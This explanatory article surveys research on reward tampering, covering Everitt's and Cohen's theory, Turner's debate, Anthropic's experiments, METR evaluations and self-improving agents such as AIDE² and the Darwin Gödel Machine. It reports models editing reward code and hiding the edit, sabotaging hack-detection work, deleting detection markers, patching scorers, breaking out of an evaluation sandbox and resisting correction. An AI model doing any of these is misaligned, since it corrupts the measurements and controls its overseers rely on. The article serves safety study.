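An agent that judges by its present settings can still tape photographs to its lens, because its current program already counts fake diamonds. Bill Hibbard proposed basing the reward on the agent's own estimate of where the diamonds are. An agent that can predict what its camera will show once the photographs come off must keep track of the real diamonds, so fakes don't change its estimate.

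The reward program then has to interpret the estimate correctly. Suppose the agent's internal model uses (0.9, 0.1) to represent 90% confidence that a square holds a diamond, but after retraining uses (0.1, 0.9) for the same belief. An unchanged reward program would now reward the opposite behaviour. The agent's observations must also reveal the truth at least some of the time, because its estimate can't contain information it never had.

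If the agent and the reward program share a camera, taping over the lens also blocks the agent's view, so the agent has some reason not to do it. That reason disappears if the reward program has its own camera. The auditor's second measurement, which exposed the false waiting times in Phoenix, therefore helps only if the people or programs under review cannot tamper with it.

Everitt and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, combining these remedies removes the incentive for both kinds of tampering. The reward function may still be poor, and an agent with no incentive to tamper can still exploit its flaws.

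### An agent that can rewrite itself

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) is about agents that can change their own goals directly. Its example is a chess program that receives a reward for winning. A bug in the program's text interface lets it replace its utility function, which scores outcomes, with one that always returns the maximum of 1.

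"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" (Everitt et al., 2016) compares three ways an agent can value a change to its own utility function. A *hedonistic* agent scores the future by whatever utility function it will have then. An *ignorant* agent uses its present function but assumes the change won't affect its behaviour. A *realistic* agent uses its present function and correctly predicts how the change would affect its behaviour.

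As an invented example, suppose normal play earns an average reward of 0.3 per move, while the modified program, which no longer has any reason to play well, would earn 0.05 per move by the original reward function. With a discount factor of 0.9 per move, receiving the same reward on every move is worth ten times receiving it once.

| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it |
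|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 3 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 3 | 3 |
| Realistic | 3 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent changes its own reward function. Afterwards it may care only about staying switched on, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent to such changes, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its original reward function.

The main theorem of Everitt, Filan and colleagues covers realistic agents that start with an optimal policy. Such an agent may still rewrite itself, but every policy it adopts chooses actions that are optimal under the original utility function. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent will not modify its utility function if it makes only strictly improving changes. The later theorem does not require that condition, so it holds even when the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

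The theorem does not cover changes to the agent's inputs. A realistic chess agent would leave its utility function alone but might still alter the chess program so that it reports a win.

Realistic agents also resist correction, for the same reason that the rock-collecting agent avoids the user. If the designers find a mistake in the utility function, the agent has a reason to stop them from fixing it. If its utility function is supposed to improve as it learns, it has a reason to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. The 2016 paper treats the ignorant agent's indifference as a risk, while the 2019 paper uses much the same indifference, because an agent that doesn't care whether its reward function changes will let the user change it.

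### Do trained agents pursue reward?

Both papers assume an agent that plans to maximise some function. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning produces agents that plan to maximise their reward.

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) study an idealised agent that must infer its goal from what it observes. They argue that it can never distinguish the reward from what the reward is meant to represent. If people send a high reward when a room is clean, the agent may conclude that its goal is a clean room or that its goal is the high reward itself. No observation can refute the second conclusion, because the agent learns about its goal only through the reward.

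A small calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why such an agent might test the idea. Cleaning earns 0.6 per step. The agent puts the chance that only the reward signal matters at 10%, in which case taking control of it would earn 1 per step. Otherwise, taking control earns nothing. If the agent is wrong, it loses 0.6 on the step it spends testing, which averages 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If it is right, it gains 0.4 on that step and on every later one, which averages 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 per step. After 14 steps, the total average gain exceeds the average loss. An agent that looked only ten steps ahead would go on cleaning, so a short planning horizon is one suggested safeguard. Cohen and colleagues discuss this and several others, and have concerns about all of them.

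The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy. Cohen asks whether researchers can design agents for which these assumptions do not hold.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is generally not what trained agents optimise. He was mainly writing about *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly. In the simplest of these, each action changes the policy's parameters w by

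Δw = α R ∇ ln π(a | s)

where α is the step size, R is the reward that followed, and π(a | s) is the probability of the action a in the state s. The reward determines how strongly training reinforces an action that the policy has already taken. It need not be an input to the policy, and nothing in the formula makes the policy predict it or plan for it.

In Turner's example, a robot learns to put rubbish in a bin while a person presses a reward button. Training reinforces whatever led the robot to the bin, such as recognising rubbish. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it has no reason to press it, because that would train it to press the button and leave the rubbish on the floor. The realistic agent reasons the same way about changing its utility function, except that the robot's present aim is a tidy room.

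He also points out that proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy assume that the program tries every action often enough, which a real robot won't do. If a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of tampering in any episode, and training lasts 10,000 episodes, there is only about a 1% chance that training will reinforce tampering.

Critics answer that a simple training method can produce a network that pursues reward. For example, Jane Wang and colleagues' gambling network learned to choose whichever lever gave more reward. Language models also weaken one of Turner's original arguments. He had assumed that an agent would learn about its task long before it learned about reward, but a language model learns about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now accepts this and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary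 training won't produce a system that reliably chooses reward over its task when it can't have both.

He distinguishes that preference from most cheating by current models, which find unintended ways to pass a test without changing the reward program. The distinction may matter less for safety than for theory. A commenter on *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* doubts that OpenAI's o3 model would seize control of its reward if it could, but adds that what such models treat as "the task" is closer to the reward than to what people want, and includes interfering with test code. A model determined to complete that kind of task could be dangerous for reasons similar to those that apply to a model that would seize control of its reward.

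Cohen and colleagues start with an agent defined as maximising expected reward, while Turner asks whether training produces such an agent, so both could be right. Behaviour alone rarely shows whether a particular model is one, since a model may seek a high score for its own sake, because it takes the score to define the task, or because a high score helps it achieve something else.

### Experiments with language models

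*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, was an early test of whether a language model that had learned mild gaming would go on to tamper with its reward. They trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour. The first rewarded agreeing with the user's political views. Later ones rewarded praising poor work, and then altering a checklist to hide unfinished tasks. The final task gave the model access to code that, it was told, computed its reward. They did not train on this task, so any tampering there had to carry over from the earlier ones.

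The fully trained model changed the reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials. In seven of those, it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model that had not been trained on the series of tasks never tampered in 100,000 trials, which puts its true rate below about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. Training the model not to flatter users in the early tasks reduced the later tampering but didn't eliminate it. Adding ordinary training for harmless behaviour throughout the series didn't prevent it.

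The comparison shows that the earlier tasks caused the tampering. The rate is less informative, because the researchers designed the series to encourage such behaviour and made the reward code easy to reach. Turner sees the low rate as support for his view, since the model could have tampered in every trial and almost never did. But the model was not trained on the final task. If it had been, each successful edit would have earned a high reward and made the next one more likely. At a rate of one in 730, 10,000 episodes would contain about 14 such edits even without reinforcement.

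In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a study closer to ordinary practice, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to make the tests report success without solving the problems. Some of its methods interfered with the testing process, so they count as tampering with the reward, not just gaming it.

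The misbehaviour then spread to other situations. When the researchers asked the model to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Training on chat conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Because the researchers told the model about the cheats and chose tasks that allowed them, the study doesn't show how often a model would discover them unaided.

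When the researchers told the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable, its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The rewards were the same with and without this instruction, so the reward alone did not determine what the model learned to pursue. This supports Turner's account of how reward works. However, the model still cheated almost every time, so the result gives little reassurance about the tests.

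### Cheating in evaluations

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, met the same problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

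The model's behaviour was the same in both calculations, and the judging rule alone changed the result by a factor of at least 23. METR did not consider the figures robust. The lower figure is too high if some cheating went unnoticed. It could also be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and METR published reports on the incident in August. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than steal the answers.

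Learning how a scorer works makes it easier to game, while changing the scorer is tampering. METR's conclusion therefore concerns both what the agents could read and what they could change. That conclusion doesn't settle the dispute about reward, because an agent might study the scorer to learn what the task requires.

### Speed or access

Nothing in these cases suggests that a criterion was safer because it changed slowly. In Denison and colleagues' final task, the reward code stayed the same unless the model edited it, but an edit took only one trial. On the grid, the settings change only when the agent passes the user or stands on one of their squares, and the standard agent walks to those squares.

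An agent that can edit its own reward criterion has more opportunities to do so when checks are further apart. If it makes an average of one edit per 730 trials, an engineer who checks the code every 100 trials has about a 13% chance of finding at least one edit at each check. After 2,200 trials, the chance that the agent has made at least one edit is about 95%.

The agents' access to the systems meant to judge or contain them mattered more. METR could recalculate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because METR controlled how attempts were judged and could still identify attempts in which the model had cheated. In Anthropic's 2025 study, the model could interfere with the tests that supplied its reward, and training reinforced the interference. The Hugging Face agents were supposed to be isolated, but the isolation failed.

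An agent may leave its reward alone even when it can change it. The untrained model in the 2024 experiment could have edited the reward code in any of 100,000 trials and never did. Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most isolation and encryption, so they try to remove the incentive to tamper. Their remedies work in theory and in a small grid environment, and they describe turning them into practical training methods as an important next step.

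## Self-improving agents: an outer loop that rewrites the inner one

Some AI agents now rewrite their own code, usually the *harness*, which is the code around a language model that runs it, gives it tools and memory, and often scores and records its results. The model stays the same. A fast loop uses the harness to solve tasks, while a slow loop rewrites the harness and keeps the versions that do better. If the harness includes the scoring code, a rewrite can also change what counts as success.

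### Public and private scores in AIDE²

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe a system called AIDE² that keeps most of the criterion out of reach. They work for its developer, Weco AI, so the results below are the company's own. The system repeats these steps:

1. An outer agent reads the earlier versions of an inner agent, together with their grades, and rewrites the code of the best version so far.
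2. The new version receives a fixed set of tasks. It has to train machine-learning models, solve problems like those in programming contests and improve the harnesses of other agents.
3. On each task it tries one program after another and receives a *public score* for each, until it has spent a fixed number of dollars.
4. It hands in one program of its own choice, which then receives a *private score* on data that the inner agent never sees.
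5. The average private score is the new version's grade. If this beats the best grade so far, the new version replaces the old one.

With T tasks, and x̂_t for the program that agent a hands in for task t, the grade is

g(a) = (1/T) Σ r_priv(x̂_t)

The acceptance rule and the budget stay fixed throughout. Without a fixed budget, a rewrite could raise its grade just by spending more.

Suppose one inner agent tunes its program until it passes all 50 public test cases, but the program passes only 30 of 50 private ones. Another agent's program passes 40 of each. The tuned program has the higher public score even though it does worse on the private cases. In practice, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the best version so far on the public score. Some of them may have been unlucky on the private data, but a rule based on public scores could have accepted them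 all.

The private scores are hidden only from the inner agent. The outer agent reads them and uses them to plan its next rewrite, so information about the private data can still enter the inner agent's code.

### Eight days and 99 proposals

The outer agent was a product that Weco's staff had developed over two years. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and the inner agents ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. In eight days it made 99 proposals, about one every two hours. Seven passed the acceptance rule, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the human-built agent on the same tasks. Two further runs produced two and four accepted rewrites.

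The starting agent always tried to improve its highest-scoring program and put its whole history into every prompt. The final agent switches between five strategies, including cautious changes and complete rewrites. Every five steps, it also tries a different strategy on its best program so far. Its prompts contain a short summary instead of the full history, which made them about 7 to 50 times shorter on the benchmarks described below. Shorter prompts cost less, so a fixed budget covers more attempts.

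### How much of the grade is luck?

Each grade depends partly on luck, because the same agent does better in some runs than in others. If 100 candidates are equally good and the luck in their grades has a standard deviation of σ, the best grade will be about 2.5σ too high on average. With σ = 0.01, this is 0.025, a third of the reported gain. With σ = 0.03, luck could explain the whole gain. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, so σ is probably larger than 0.007.

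Luck also produces a series of accepted rewrites. Among equally good candidates, the second has a one in two chance of beating the first, the third has a one in three chance of beating both, and so on. With 99 rewrites, this gives

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

acceptances on average. The three runs had seven, four and two, an average of 4.3, so the number of accepted rewrites is not evidence of improvement.

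The timing of the records is better evidence. Lucky records become rarer as the best grade rises, and luck alone would produce only about 1.4 records on average from step 25 onwards. The eight-day run had five, at steps 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. But this was the most successful of the three runs, which weakens the evidence somewhat.

Testing on new tasks avoids the problem, because an agent that was lucky during selection is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. Srikanth and colleagues tested the agents on four external benchmarks that were not used in the run. The table gives the scores with their standard errors.

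| Agent | ALE-Bench (contest problems) | MLE-Bench (machine learning) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | FML-Bench (research code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| Best after 50 steps | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| Final agent | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Human-built agent | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

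The final agent beats the starting agent by at least 2.5 standard errors on every benchmark, so selection luck is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Its advantage over the human-built agent is less clear. It is well ahead on ALE-Bench, but leads by only about one standard error on MLE-Bench and by much less on FML-Bench. Its large lead in weather forecasting comes from a single task with three runs. The second half of the eight-day run brought a clear gain only on ALE-Bench.

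The benchmarks don't show how reliably the method works, because all the evolved agents in the table come from one run. Three of the four benchmarks also use the same kinds of task as the selection process. The exception is weather forecasting, where both evolved agents found nearly the same improvement every time.

### Less reward hacking, and a patch to the scorer

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on a type of task not used in the run. The agents had to speed up kernels, which are small programs for graphics chips, and saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into the training code of three neural networks. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel had seemed more than 2% faster by itself but crashed or lost more than half of its speed-up in the training code.

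The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% after 50 steps and 32% for the final agent, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. With 38 combinations of kernel and network, these percentages correspond to about 21, 15, 12 and 15 cases, so the final agent had only about three fewer cases than the human-built one. The measure counts kernels that crash by accident as well as those that exploit the test, so more careful programming could explain part of the improvement.

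The results don't show which rewrites caused the decline. One possible cause is a new reminder in the prompts about the private test, with an instruction to write solutions that generalise. Another new safeguard, a penalty on unusually high scores, never changed which program the agent submitted.

The final agent's code also contains a patch that affects private scoring. One task's private scoring script had a bug that made it crash on every test case if any single case failed. With the patch, a program that fails one case out of 20 keeps its results for the other 19 instead of losing all 20.

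Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a sign of good behaviour because the system repaired the faulty evaluation instead of exploiting it. But changing the scoring script without authorisation is tampering, even if the change fixes a real fault. It can also raise an agent's grade when the agent has not become better at solving problems. The external benchmarks have their own scoring, so the patch doesn't explain the gains there. The patch also shows that keeping data private is not enough to protect a criterion if the agent's code can affect the scoring program.

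### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some earlier systems allowed edits to more of the measurement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming agent that modifies its own code. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine instead tests each change on programming tasks.

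It keeps an archive of all working versions. At each step it chooses a parent, favouring versions with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own test, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of itself. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. In the main run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, so a rule like AIDE²'s would have rejected them.

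In 80 steps over about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Progress tapered off early when the original agent made all the edits. Results were also worse when there was no archive and each step built on the latest version. The best agent from this run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a different programming benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the original agent, which suggests that it had not just adapted to one test.

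Zhang and colleagues also report a case of what they call objective hacking. The agent's language model sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and result, such as all tests passing, without running anything. To detect this, the researchers had the harness add special markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The researchers then ran the machine for 150 steps to try to stop these hallucinations.

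One version scored 1.67 out of 2 through genuine improvements, such as filtering out invented tool results. Another reached a perfect 2 after two modifications by deleting the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The detector then found nothing because the model had no markers to imitate, but the hallucinations continued.

This is tampering, because the agent changed the measurement. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and they found that objective hacking was more frequent when they did not hide it. But the agent could still edit the code containing the markers that the detector relied on.

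### HyperAgents

The Darwin Gödel Machine still used a fixed procedure to turn test logs into instructions for the next edit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed this restriction. Their HyperAgents system puts the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes edits into a single program, which can rewrite both parts and so change how the slow loop searches for improvements. The evaluation procedure stays fixed, and so does the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

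The system learned to keep a memory between steps and to track its own performance. Versions developed on paper review and robot reward design were also good at improving agents that grade mathematical proofs. Most of this benefit came from the part that proposes edits. Zhang and colleagues caution that the experiments do not show that improvement speeds itself up or continues without limit.

### An audit of the edits

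In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for suspect edits in the published runs of five systems. In one example, two lines in a large and mostly harmless edit replaced the calculated accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saved it.

They classify each suspect edit by where it acts: running an agent, evaluating it, selecting a version, recording results or passing material on to later versions. They also give it one of seven labels for what went wrong, including a record that no longer matches the event, access to forbidden data and missing results. The two-line edit is a recording fault because the saved value misrepresents the result.

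No one had labelled the real edits as honest or suspect, so Wang and colleagues built a test for possible auditors. They had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, insert pairs of edits into real code changes. The two edits in a pair had the same location and apparent purpose, but only one was tampering. They tested eight language models as auditors. GPT-5.6 Luna found 74.9% of the planted tampering and flagged 6.3% of the harmless counterparts. The larger Sol found 86.7% but cost about 30 times as much to run, so they used Luna to audit the real runs.

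| System | What it changes | Iterations with at least one finding |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | The design of agents | 84.6% |
| HyperAgents | The agent and its method of improvement | 73.6% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | 63.1% |
| ScientistOne | Research files and settings, but not its own harness | 29.6% |
| AFlow | The sequence of steps in a workflow | 18.3% |

Early edits often lasted. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agents after 80 to 100 iterations. These final agents averaged 5.2 and 3.5 findings respectively, compared with 0.3 for AFlow, whose runs were much shorter. A new version inherits its parent's code, so a suspect edit stays until a later rewrite happens to remove it. If the edit raises the score, selection also favours the versions that have it.

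The percentages count what Luna flagged, not confirmed tampering. The false-positive rate of 6.3% applies to one harmless edit, and an iteration can contain many. With 15 independent harmless edits like the planted ones, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 62%, close to the rate for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms, because the planted ones were deliberately similar to tampering. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted cases. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of its findings in real runs by hand, but the rates for whole systems still depend on Luna's judgement. Luna may also detect tampering by Sol, a model from the same family, more easily than tampering by other models.

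The audit counts an edit that breaks a required procedure as tampering, whether or not it improves the score, so some findings may be ordinary bugs. Half of the findings in HyperAgents are procedural violations of this kind. An agent can also damage evaluation code in its own files without affecting an official score that a separate program calculates. The findings therefore don't show that the published scores are false. The audit did not include AIDE², so it can't show whether private grading reduces such edits.

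### Faster search towards a wrong target

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, built a mathematical model of what happens when the evaluator is wrong. In their model, each member of a population chooses between two actions. The environment rewards the first action with probability p and the second the rest of the time. A group grows fastest in the long run if a share p of its members chooses the first action. If a share f chooses it instead, the loss in growth per generation is

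p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

which is a KL divergence. An agent tries n variants of its behaviour in each generation, keeps the one that the evaluator rates best and then learns a little more from the same evaluator. If the evaluator aims at the wrong value of f, the agent approaches that value. More variants bring it there sooner.

Suppose, for example, that the right value is 0.6, the evaluator's target is 0.8 and the agent starts at 0.4. The measured loss falls throughout. The true loss falls from 0.081 to zero as the agent moves to 0.6, then rises to 0.105 as it continues to 0.8. A language model trained for too long against a reward model follows a similar course. With the learning settings from Lo and Zhao's illustration, and at the long-run rate, the agent would remove 99% of the measured loss in about 5.6 generations with one variant and 3.2 with ten.

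Lo and Zhao also include a second group that already behaves correctly. Natural selection depends on the real environment, not the evaluator, so this group eventually takes over. The speed of the correction depends on how much harm the evaluator's error does. The last column below uses the model's long-run rate.

| Evaluator's target (right value 0.6) | The agent's lasting true loss | Generations for selection to remove 99% of the population's loss |
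|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.192 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 0.105 | 22 |
| 0.55 | 0.005 | 450 |

A small error therefore lasts much longer than a large one, because the group with the right behaviour has only a slight advantage. Trying more variants gets the agent to the wrong target sooner but does not speed up the long-run correction. Faster search can still be worthwhile when the error is small, since an agent with a target of 0.55 ends up much better off than it was at 0.4.

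The correction requires a group that already has the right behaviour and a test that the evaluator does not control, and a self-improving agent may have neither. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses the same kind of fallible score to determine which versions are likely to have offspring. Lo and Zhao cite its deleted markers as an example of the problem. Their model keeps the evaluator's target fixed, which excludes tampering, so it may underestimate the danger for agents that can edit their own evaluation.

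### When the slow loop is automated too

AIDE² automates the slow loop's proposals but leaves its acceptance rule fixed. Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether an evolved agent could take over as the outer agent. They took the best version after 50 steps of the eight-day run and compared it with the human-built agent in three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The evolved agent seemed to improve its grade sooner, but the runs varied too much to show a difference. The evolved agent was better at research tasks but not clearly better at improving research agents, which it would have to be for progress to accelerate in this way.

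AI companies also use their models to develop the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* attributes over 80% of the code merged at the company in May 2026 to Claude. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It also reported no sustained doubling of the pace of its research. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, so the measurement depends partly on the systems being measured.

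These figures are compatible. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the true effect could be larger. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviews an earlier Anthropic risk report, objects that the company's argument does not account for a large acceleration before research is fully automated. The review covers models only up to Claude Opus 4.6, so it does not assess the later figures.

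Human review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Suppose writing used to take three quarters of the time and review one quarter. Making the writing ten times faster would make the whole process only about three times faster, and review would then take 77% of the time.

This gives a company a strong reason to automate the review as well. If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may make the same mistake in both roles. A separate test with private data can still catch some of these mistakes if neither the writer nor the reviewer can edit the test, its scoring program or the record of its results. People would also have to replace the test occasionally, because every choice based on its results reveals a little about the private data.
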